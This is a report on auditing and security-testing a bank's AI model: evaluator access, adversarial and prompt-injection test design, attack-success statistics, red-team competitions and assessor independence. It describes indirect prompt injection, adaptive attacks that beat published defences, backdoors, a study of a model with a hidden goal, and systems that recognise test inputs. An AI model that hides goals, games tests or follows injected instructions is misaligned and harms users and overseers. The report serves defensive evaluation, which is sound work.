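For this standard, access to documents and staff is the most valuable level of access, because so many of the provisions concern conduct. Access to the model's weights helps with surprisingly few of them. It doesn't help even with the provision on protecting confidential weights (5.2.1-4.2), because the assessor needs to see the servers' access settings to check that.

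Weights matter more for finding flaws in the model. A tester who can only query the model has to guess how to change a prompt after seeing each answer. Access to the weights lets the tester calculate which changes to the input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, train a copy further to see what it is capable of, or examine its internal activity. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adding that documents, code and internal test results let auditors examine the development process and aim their tests better. They also argued that auditors should disclose what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret the results.

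*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, offers some direct evidence. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference came from access, and a hidden goal isn't the same as a security flaw. Still, the result fits the earlier argument, because one way the successful teams found the goal was by analysing the training data.

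The best argument for query-only assessment is that it is realistic, since most attackers of a hosted assistant can only send it queries. But attackers may have months and the assessor perhaps a week, and extra access can make up for some of the missing time. An assessor limited to queries should at least use ordinary customer accounts, so that the bank can't provide a safer version of the assistant than its customers get.

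### Keeping the evidence confidential

The most useful evidence is often the most dangerous to share, since a threat model may list weaknesses the bank hasn't fixed and conversation logs contain customers' personal data. ETSI warns that attackers could use a model bill of materials to plan attacks faster and more cheaply. It suggests choosing items that suit the application rather than aiming for a complete list, dividing them into public and private, and strictly controlling access to the private ones. But an assessor can't tell an omission made for security from one that hides a problem, so the private part should be complete, even if few people may read it.

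The bank can let the assessor read sensitive documents on its premises without taking copies. For weights and training data, the assessor can have a test program run on the developer's machines and take away only the results. This protects the developer's secrets but lets the developer control what the program can access, so the assessor should check that the hash of the model on those machines matches that of the model in use. If a document has blacked-out passages, the assessor can ask to see the full version on site and record its hash.

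Under ETSI's guidance, documentation of logs containing personal data should address the legal basis for processing them, storage security and restrictions on access. The assessor often doesn't need customers' names, so the bank can replace each name with one code used throughout the logs. The assessor can then still see whether one customer's session opened another's account.

The assessor's security matters too, because a firm that keeps the threat models of thirty banks is an attractive target for attackers. Deleting everything after the assessment would reduce that risk, but the assessor then couldn't defend its verdict if someone disputed it. A reasonable compromise is for the assessor to keep its notes, the sample list and a hash of each document, while the contract requires the bank to keep the documents for an agreed period. The assessor can then use the hashes to check whether a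 document the bank later produces is the version that was assessed.

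## Designing tests of resistance to attack

Records can show that the bank tested its assistant, but an assessor who wants to know how well the assistant resists attack needs to measure that resistance. EN 304 223 requires testing but doesn't specify the attacks or a pass threshold, so testers have to find methods elsewhere.

NIST's AI 100-2 E2025 (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning. ETSI's TR 104 066, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), covers ways to attack a model and judge the result. ETSI's TR 103 910 (2025) covers testing machine-learning systems more generally, including their accuracy and fairness. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, says in *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* that it developed TR 103 910 with the University of Göttingen and the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

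None of these is a ready-made test plan for the bank. TR 104 066 (ETSI, 2024) covers only individual components, not how they work together in a system. It has no clause on prompt injection, poisoning or extraction, and many of its techniques come from research on images.

### Describing the attacker

A low attack success rate means little unless the reader knows the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and effort, so the tester should write these down before the test starts.

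NIST groups attackers' goals by the harm they cause. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce the results they want, or get it to leak information about its training data or the model itself. For a test, the goal has to be a specific event, such as a banking assistant giving the balance of test account B to someone logged in to test account A.

Access means the parts of the system that the attacker can use or change. NIST's list ranges from sending queries to changing the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. A fraudster with an ordinary account can query the bank's assistant and upload documents, while an employee may also be able to edit the help pages it searches.

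A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker sees little more than its answers. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a 2020 paper, passes on a recommendation to assume that as little as possible is secret, as cryptographers do. Following this advice, the bank would give the tester the system prompt and a description of the filter, so that the result would still hold if either leaked.

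Effort covers people, time, money and queries. The paper also notes that a reasonable attacker will probably prefer an easier route to the same goal. If a fraudster can get a customer's password with a fake email, the bank has better uses for its money than a test that assumes the fraudster will spend six months working on the model to read one balance.

Two profiles for the bank might look like this:

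| | Opportunistic fraudster | Former contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | See another customer's balance | Transfer money to an outside account |
| Knowledge | What any customer can see | System prompt and filter rules |
| Access | One account, uploaded documents | Ten accounts and one altered help page |
| Effort | One day, 500 queries | Two weeks, 20,000 queries |

The assistant could easily pass against the fraudster and fail against the contractor, so the report should include the profile next to the result.

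### Choosing the attacks

The tester needs at least one attack for each route in the profile, including typed messages, uploaded documents and help pages. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) recommends choosing test techniques according to risk. For the bank, this would mean spending more time on transfers than on rude answers.

Attacks also differ in strength. ETSI compares twenty techniques for crafting adversarial inputs, rating each on how much computation it takes, how many queries it needs and how small a change it makes to the input. The well-known fast gradient sign method takes little computation but gets a low rating for the quality of its examples. The Carlini/Wagner attack gets a very high quality rating but takes a lot of computation. A supplier that reports results only for the fast gradient sign method may have shown only that its model resists a weak attack.

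A fixed test uses the same collection of attacks every time. ETSI considers such collections justifiable because adversarial inputs made for one model often work on others. Fixed tests take few resources to run and are good for comparing successive versions of an assistant. But developers can tune a filter to block the collection, and ETSI warns that a system might be designed to recognise test inputs.

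In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and changes the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks get past many published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules). Evaluators therefore need an adaptive test to judge whether a system withstands attacks. They can use a fixed set of attacks as a quick check between assessments.

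The results of adaptive tests depend on the tester's skill, so a clean result may mean that the assistant is strong or that the tester is weak. One useful control is to have the tester also attack a copy of the assistant with its filter switched off. If the tester can't break that copy either, the clean result on the real assistant is less convincing. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* recommends a similar precaution for white-box attacks, because testers have often applied them incorrectly and got wrong results.

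The tester also has to decide when to stop. For ordinary software, testers often measure how much of the code their tests have run. Researchers have proposed equivalents for neural networks. One is neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the test inputs activate. ETSI's printed formula counts only neurons that every test input activates, so adding inputs could never raise the score. It should presumably count neurons that at least one input activates. ETSI warns against relying on coverage alone and suggests stopping at a robustness goal the tester set beforehand. For an adaptive test of the assistant, the effort in the attacker profile is a more practical limit.

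### Deciding what counts as a success

In software testing, an oracle is the mechanism that decides whether a test passed. ETSI lists the oracle as a particular difficulty in testing AI, because testers don't know all the correct results in advance.

The best way to judge whether an attack on a tool-using assistant succeeded is to check the state of the system afterward. A bank, for example, can set up test accounts and check whether money moved between them, or put an invented account number in one customer's file and search every outgoing message for it. Neither check requires anyone to interpret what the assistant wrote.

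Some attack goals, such as getting the assistant to give misleading advice, require judgement to assess. The tester can use human judges or another language model, but should have people check a random sample of the verdicts. If the judge misses one in five successful attacks, a measured success rate of 1% means the true rate is 1.25%.

Another option is metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks whether the answers to related inputs have the expected relationship, without needing to know the right answer to any of them. For example, adding a polite greeting to a request for someone else's account balance shouldn't change whether the assistant refuses, so a change is a fault.

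Small differences in what counts as a successful attack can make two success rates incomparable. *The Attacker Moves Second* included a competition in which human attackers succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Its automated attacks only had to get the attacker's task completed. The stricter rule makes sense if the attacker wants to avoid notice. The looser rule is better for the bank's verdict, because a fraudulent transfer is a loss whether or not the customer also got an answer.

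The tester should also run a few hundred ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless to customers.

### What the main kinds of test measure

#### Adversarial inputs

ETSI recommends comparing a model's performance on clean inputs with its performance on adversarial ones. Suppose a bank uses a model to detect forged identity cards, and the model judges 960 of 1,000 photos correctly. The tester then alters the photos within an agreed limit, and the model judges only 720 correctly, all of them among the original 960. The attack succeeded on 240 of the 960 photos the model had judged correctly, a success rate of 25%. Dividing the 280 wrong answers by all 1,000 photos would give 28%, but this would include 40 mistakes the model made without an attack.

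The result depends on the agreed limit on how an attacker may change an image. The limit may restrict how many pixels the attacker changes, how much any one pixel changes, or the total size of the change. The result applies only to the kind of change the limit describes, so a model that withstands faint noise may still fail on a photo of a tilted card.

#### Prompt injection against an agent

This test measures how often an attacker can get an outcome they want by placing instructions in the assistant's input. The tester gives the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising a letter, and places the attacker's instructions in the letter. The assistant should have its real tools and permissions but work with test accounts, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

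As in the earlier lookup tool example, the tester should also count attacks that the model followed but the access controls blocked.

#### Poisoning

A tester can't measure resistance to poisoning by querying the finished assistant, because the attack happens earlier. The tester can instead add harmless marked records to a copy of the bank's data pipeline. If the tester adds 100 and the bank's checks stop 85, 15% get through. The tester can then train a copy of the model on the data that gets through and check whether its behaviour changes.

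For a backdoor, the tester must use this second step to measure both how often the copy misbehaves when the trigger is present and how well it performs when the trigger is absent. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs the system receives in use, so the tester has to simulate both kinds of control.

These tests show how well the bank would handle the kinds of poisoned data the tester tried, but not whether someone has already poisoned the model. Failing to find an unknown trigger is only weak evidence that nobody has.

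#### Extraction of models and data

A model extraction test measures how good a copy an attacker can make with a given number of queries. The tester trains an imitation on the model's answers and counts how often the two agree on new inputs. To tell how much the attacker gained, the tester also needs a baseline, which is how often the original agrees with a model trained without any stolen answers. If the imitation agrees on 94% of inputs and the baseline is 90%, the stolen answers raised agreement by four percentage points.

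To test whether the model leaks training data, the bank can plant invented records before training and later check whether the model reproduces them. A random ten-digit account number is useful because a model that hasn't memorised it has a one in ten billion chance of producing it in one try. Without planted records, the tester has to compare the output with the real training data, because language models can generate plausible records of customers who don't exist.

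In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The number of people the attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging almost no one is a better measure of its success than average accuracy. Suppose a tester has 1,000 records that were in the training data and 1,000 that weren't. An attack that identifies 20 people in the training data with certainty and guesses at random for the rest will be right about 50.5% of the time. That accuracy is close to chance, even though the attacker has learned something private about 20 people.

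### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose a tester makes n attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen attempts, this is about 3/n.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
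|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A tester needs 299 attempts, all unsuccessful, to claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. Ten unsuccessful attempts rule out very little, since ten attacks in a row could fail by luck even if a quarter of attacks succeed overall.

The bound also applies when some attacks succeed, although the formula is more complicated. In the earlier example of two assessors who each saw 6 successes in 400 attempts, the measured rate was 1.5%, but the upper bound was about 2.9%. The assessor who tolerated 2% and passed the assistant had therefore not shown that its rate was below 2%.

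#### The cost of a strict rule

The pass criterion "no success in 300 attempts" is simple, and it supports a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed because an assistant with a true attack success rate of 1% would pass only about 5% of the time. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the claim requires, would fail about 26% of the time. Its developer might be tempted to repeat the test until the assistant passes, which would make the result meaningless.

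A longer test can allow a few successes and support the same claim:

| Pass criterion | Chance of failure at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| No success in 299 attempts | 26% |
| At most 1 success in 473 | 8% |
| At most 2 successes in 628 | 3% |

This is fairer to good systems, but it means an assistant can pass even though the tester has seen it fail. That may be acceptable if the failure was a misleading sentence. If the assistant disclosed another customer's balance, the bank should find and fix the cause, however rarely the attack succeeds.

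#### From one attempt to many

The limit on an attack's success rate per attempt should depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose the bank wants to limit an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts to a 5% chance of succeeding. The success rate per attempt then has to be below about 0.0005%, and demonstrating that would take nearly 600,000 attempts without a single success. The bank would do better to limit the number of queries, block suspicious accounts, and protect transfers with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model.

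### When attempts are not independent

All these figures assume independent attempts, and testers can easily break this assumption without noticing. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. This could mean that every prompt works 1% of the time, or that 1% of prompts work every time. If a tester uses 3 prompts and repeats each 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 95% in the first situation and about 3% in the second. With 300 different prompts used once each, the chance is about 95% in both.

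A tester with a limited budget should generally try more prompts rather than repeat the same ones. The prompts also need to use different ideas, because 300 rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason. Once a prompt has worked, repeating it shows how reliably it works.

A real attacker can learn about the filter from each refusal and deliberately use that to improve the next attempt, so the attempts are not independent. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance of succeeding within 100 attempts is more than 99%, compared with about 10% if it stays at 0.1% per attempt. The steady improvement is invented for the example, but it shows how far a calculation that assumes independent attempts can underestimate the risk.

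An attacker who learns that one prompt works every time has no reason to return to the others and can share it. After that, the average success rate across all the test prompts is a poor measure of the danger.

A more basic problem is that the upper bound treats the attacks in the test as a random sample of similar attacks, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from. The bound is a fair summary of a fixed test. For an adaptive test, it is more honest to report a result such as "two experts with the system prompt failed to obtain a balance in ten working days and 20,000 queries".

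### Two large red-team competitions

In red teaming, people play the attacker to find weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break specific policies. The agents ran on 22 language models. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

Indirect attacks, which place the instructions in content from third parties, worked much better than direct ones:

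| Policy violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

This is good evidence that testing only through the chat window isn't enough for an assistant that reads documents. The gap was largest for prohibited actions, which for the bank would include unauthorised transfers.

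A report also has to define its denominator. In the overall figures, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, but the published average across all categories is 12.7%. The two percentages must come from different ways of counting or averaging the attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition and suggests one way this can happen. It separates chats, in which a participant tries an attack and sees the response, from submissions, in which the participant asks for an official verdict. Participants will mostly submit attacks that seem to have worked. Someone who runs 50 chats, makes 2 submissions and succeeds once has a success rate of 2% per chat or 50% per submission.

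The later competition covered 13 models and 37 harmful behaviours in two main waves over two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies sponsored it. The organisers gave the models anonymous names that differed between participants, to reduce bias in which models people chose to attack. They also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models to make the comparison fairer. A company that uses one of those models with reasoning on would need to test that configuration separately.

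In the 2025 competition, repeated attempts with a subset of the attacks brought the success rate close to 100% for most models within ten queries. The attacks also worked on models outside the competition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Companies have since released newer models, so neither competition gives a current attack success rate for the bank's assistant, but both designs are worth copying.

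### Rating how strong an attacker must be

The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, use "attack potential" to measure how hard an attack is. Evaluators follow the framework's manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). They give each attack points on several factors and add them up. A product meets a given level of resistance if every attack that works requires more points than an attacker at that level has.

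EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, a document that adapts the method to one type of secure computer system, lists the five factors as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, give the point ranges for four of them. Elapsed time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts, and knowledge of the product from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets. Window of opportunity runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.

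Suppose several experts spend seven months finding a text that makes the bank's assistant disclose balances. They use public information, unlimited access and ordinary laptops, so the attack scores 19 for time, 8 for expertise and 0 for the other factors. The total of 27 makes it a very hard attack by Common Criteria standards. If one of the experts then posts the text online, the same attack scores only 1 for a teenager who copies it that evening.

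The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) has evaluators rate finding an attack separately from using it, then add the two scores because both are part of the complete attack. This is reasonable for smartcards, since even an attacker with full instructions may need time and equipment for each card. But when one person discovers an attack on a hosted assistant, thousands of others can use it with almost no effort. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks catastrophic and considers remote attacks much more interesting than physical ones for connected devices.

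The individual factors fit AI unevenly:

| Factor | How well it fits an attack on the assistant |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Poorly, since a program can try thousands of prompts overnight. The number of queries is a better measure. |
| Expertise | Well for finding an attack, but copying one needs none. |
| Knowledge | Well, because the system prompt, filter rules and weights are secrets of different value. For an open-weight model, the weights count as public. |
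| Window of opportunity | Well, if it reflects how many queries the bank allows before it blocks an account. |
| Equipment | Poorly for prompts, which need only a laptop, but better for attacks that train a copy of the model. |

The method also does not readily account for chance. An attack on an assistant may work one time in fifty, and whether that matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

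An AI version would therefore need to count queries, include the success rate, and judge a published or easily copied attack only by the effort needed to use it. EURO-MILS has already adapted the factors to its systems, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) does the same for another kind of product. Until someone writes such a supplement for AI, a scheme owner can state in words how strong an attacker the assistant has to resist.

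### Robustness certificates

A test covers only the attacks that someone tried. For some models, a mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind. ETSI defines a model as locally robust around an input if every other input within a distance δ of it gets the same classification. A proof that a model is locally robust around a particular input is called a robustness certificate.

Randomised smoothing is one way to get such certificates. The system makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original photo can't alter the mix of noisy copies much, so if one answer wins by a large enough margin, no small change can alter the result.

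The noise for each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, and p is more than one half, the answer can't change within a radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the straight-line distance between two photos, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixel values.

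Suppose the bank's forgery detector uses σ = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It classifies 920 of 1,000 noisy copies of an identity card as "genuine". Since this is a sample, the tester uses a 95% lower bound on the true share, which is about 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The tester can be 95% confident that no change smaller than 0.64 will turn this answer into "forged".

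The guarantee is strong, but it covers only very small changes to the image. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over all of them can alter each by only 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The certificate gives no protection against a sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by 0.5, because that change has a distance of about 43, nearly seventy times the certified radius.

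The certificate covers only one photo, so the tester has to repeat the calculation for others and report the share that reach a chosen radius. It certifies that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong, so a forged card can have a certificate for "genuine". It applies only to the voting system, which has to run the model a thousand times for each photo.

Certificates help even less with the bank's assistant. Prompt injection can add whole paragraphs, and there is no obvious measure of distance between sentences that reflects how differently a model will respond to them. For example, "send the money" and "don't send the money" differ by one word but give opposite instructions.

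*PROSAC* (2024) proposes a statistical guarantee that a model is robust against one specific attack, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks invented later. ETSI also describes global robustness, which would cover all inputs, but warns that it may be infeasible to calculate for large networks. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and that most defences are used because they seem to work in practice. For an assistant built on a language model, the assessor will have to rely on testing, together with proofs and checks for the ordinary code around the model.

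### Recording the test

Another tester should be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. Besides the fingerprint of the assistant's configuration, the record should include:

- the attacker profile, and the pass criterion with the date on which the tester fixed it
- every attack text or altered file, with its hash
- the version and settings of any program that generated attacks, including its random seeds
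- every attempt in order, including failed and abandoned ones, with the full responses and tool calls
- the rules or model that judged success, and the results of the human checks

The order of attempts matters in an adaptive test because it shows how much the tester had learned before the first success. The record of these attempts is dangerous because it contains working attacks. The tester can publish the method and hashes of the attack texts, and give the texts themselves only to people who need them.

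A second tester shouldn't expect identical results, even with identical attacks. Suppose one laboratory records 12 successes in 400 attempts and another records 20. The rates are 3% and 5%, but if the true rate is the same for both, a gap at least this large will appear by chance about 15% of the time. If the second laboratory records 40 successes, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the laboratories should compare records to find out whether the assistant, the attacks or the judging differed.

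## Who assesses, and how their competence and independence are checked

If two experts attack the bank's assistant for ten days without success, the reliability of that result depends on the experts' skill and honesty. The bank's customers can't judge these themselves, so they depend on someone else to check the experts.

### The chain above an assessor

In the EU, national accreditation bodies check assessors' competence and independence. Each member state has one, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the private firms that test, inspect and certify. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues describe how this arrangement applies to AI. They all work for Germany's accreditation body but don't write on its behalf. An association called European co-operation for Accreditation publishes opinions on which standard an assessor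 should meet for each legal procedure. The opinions aren't binding, but they help countries trust each other's assessors.

A laboratory accredited to test electrical appliances hasn't shown that it can test a language model by attacking it, so a buyer should read the scope of the accreditation as well as check for the logo.

| Standard | Applies to | Main requirements | Left open for AI security |
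|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competent staff, suitable facilities, validated methods, estimates of uncertainty | Which attack methods are valid, and how to allow for the tester's skill |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Competent evaluation, and a decision by someone who didn't do the evaluation | Which tests a scheme should include |
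| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditors of management systems | Competent audit teams, impartial decisions, repeat visits | Whether the product resists attack |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems, in addition to 17021-1 | Experience with AI, stricter rules on conflicts of interest | Skill in attacking models |

The requirement for validated methods is hard to meet for some attack tests. A laboratory can validate a fixed set of attacks by showing that different technicians get similar results. In an adaptive test, however, two good testers will try different attacks. The laboratory could still have its testers attack systems with known weaknesses and record how many they find. Without a check like this, its estimate of uncertainty covers only random variation, although the tester's skill may affect the results more.

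Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under 17021-1 alone doesn't show that a body can assess a technical system, because that standard covers only how an organisation manages its work. The European association prefers 17065 for the AI Act's main third-party procedure, since the assessor has to examine the system's technical documentation as well as the provider's quality management. Some older product laws use 17021-1 instead, and for those the association also requires auditors to be able to make professional judgements about the product.

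Jacobs and colleagues consider these requirements adequate. That seems right for the general division of work, but "product knowledge" is a loose test for AI security. An auditor might understand well what the bank's assistant is for but not know how to get a hidden instruction past its filter.

### Auditors of AI management systems

The standard for auditing AI management systems, which was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC reviewed the field in 2024, came out in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) set unusually specific requirements for people. Each auditor needs:

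- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years

An audit team leader normally needs experience of three AI management-system audits. Hardly anyone had this when the standard was new, so three information-security audits are an acceptable substitute until the end of 2027. This is practical, but some of the first AI certificates will come from teams whose leader has mostly audited information security.

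ISO/IEC requires the team to know about information security only "if applicable", and its list of competences doesn't include testing a model against attack. The certificate must carry a notice that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. A bank whose supplier has this certificate still needs someone to test the assistant by attacking it, as it would if the supplier had an information-security certificate.

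Under the standard, the certifier asks the client before the audit which records are too confidential to show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit can't go ahead. The certifier also can't outsource the audit to another firm, which prevents a well-known firm from selling an audit that an unknown one carries out.

### The skills needed and the supply of people

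Assessing the bank's assistant requires skills in testing access controls, writing and adapting prompt injections, calculating what can be concluded from 400 failed attempts, and auditing records. It also requires enough knowledge of banking to notice when a harmless-looking answer would help a fraudster. Few people can do all of this. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a team cover most of the required knowledge collectively, though every auditor has to understand AI. A bank choosing an assessor should ask who will do the work and what those people have tested before.

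It is hard to tell how many such people there are. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But the roadmap defines assurance as any way of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so many of these companies may do no security testing. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and the department says they face numerous barriers.

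The department expected that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Increasing the number of experienced assessors at that rate would be difficult, because under the ISO/IEC requirements an auditor needs four years of relevant work before starting. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so the roadmap's plans now depend on its successor.

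The pool of assessors is much smaller for the most advanced models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, estimated that there are a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with the developers during their careers. Excluding everyone with such a connection might leave nobody competent to do the work.

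### What the Commission wants from evaluators

The European Commission's AI Office has started to define who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones). The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) in a July workshop asked for people who had evaluated such models well or had a strong publication record on the subject. Nineteen organisations took part, and the office published its report in October.

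According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office proposed to score evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators are qualified if they have expertise in the area of risk and the skills to evaluate a model for it, and independent if the developer has no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Participants broadly liked the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

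In such a small field, scoring independence is better than applying a yes-or-no rule, because a score can distinguish an evaluator with one former employee of the developer from one that gets most of its income from the developer. But competence and independence need separate minimum scores, so that excellent technical skills can't make up for a serious conflict of interest.

The proposal concerns evaluators of models, so it wouldn't directly cover a firm that assesses the bank's assistant against EN 304 223. A scheme owner could still use its criteria.

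### Who pays, who advises and who controls access

The bank normally chooses and pays its assessor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that this is particularly risky for small assessors, which may depend on one AI company for much of their income. Assessors' staff may also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for the one they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically push findings in management's favour.

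Letting organisations choose their assessor can distort results even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors interpret the provisions somewhat differently, and each has a 30% chance of passing a bank's weak AI assistant. If these chances are independent, a bank that tries one assessor after another has an 83% chance of getting a pass from one of the five. A scheme can prevent this by requiring assessors to register each assessment before it starts, so that buyers can see the failed and abandoned ones.

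A second conflict arises when the assessor also gives advice, because it may then be judging its own work. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. ISO/IEC bar certifiers of AI management systems from advising their certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certifiers also can't do a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach public courses with generic content and point out room for improvement, as long as they don't recommend a specific solution when doing the latter.

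The ban applies to advice on a management system, so it wouldn't cover a sales partnership. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would get employee-like access to the company. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Such a deal could still give an evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting its partner, so an accredited certifier would have to treat it as a risk to impartiality and deal with it.

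The developer's third source of influence is access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work when it got four days instead. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

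Certifiers are in a stronger position than these evaluators because their clients can't get a certificate without them. OpenAI could release Astra regardless of what SecureBio found. This is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations would change the balance of power. An assessor of the bank's assistant has some of this power if the bank's customers or regulators insist on a certificate, but very little if the bank wants the assessment only for marketing.

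### How well the safeguards work

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. AEF-1 includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, and SecureBio's answers let anyone see how little time it had, but disclosing this didn't get it more time. Disclosure helps a careful reader discount a result, but it doesn't help a customer who sees only that an outside firm tested the model.

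An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other conflicts of interest. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, apart from some free computing. It has disclosed that the free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close friends or relatives who work for the companies. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. This is probably realistic in a small field, but it leaves METR to judge its own conflicts.

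After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded and collectively funded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. No single owner paid the inspector's wages, and the association would lose money if a boiler it had passed exploded. AI firms could similarly pay into a fund that assigns assessors. Insurance would be harder to copy, because insurers have little past data for pricing the risk of a prompt injection that affects thousands of customers at once.

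Other safeguards are still under discussion for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* in a January 2027 workshop asks whether these evaluators should rotate and whether they should wait before taking certain jobs. It also asks who should grade them, how to settle disputes over scope, and when a developer may delay or redact a report. Rotation has a drawback, since an evaluator who leaves after a year takes away knowledge that the next one will have to relearn.

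### Checking whether laboratories agree

Accreditors can inspect a laboratory's procedures, but the more direct check is to give several laboratories the same thing to test. This is a proficiency test. The organiser compares each result with a reference value and calculates

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By common convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while a laboratory with a z of 3 or above, or −3 or below, has to find out what went wrong.

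Suppose twelve laboratories each send the same 400 attacks to an identical copy of the bank's assistant. The reference success rate is 4%, and the organiser allows a standard deviation of one percentage point. A laboratory that reports 5% has a z-score of 1, which is acceptable. One that reports 8% has a z-score of 4, perhaps because it counts attacks that the lookup tool blocked as successes.

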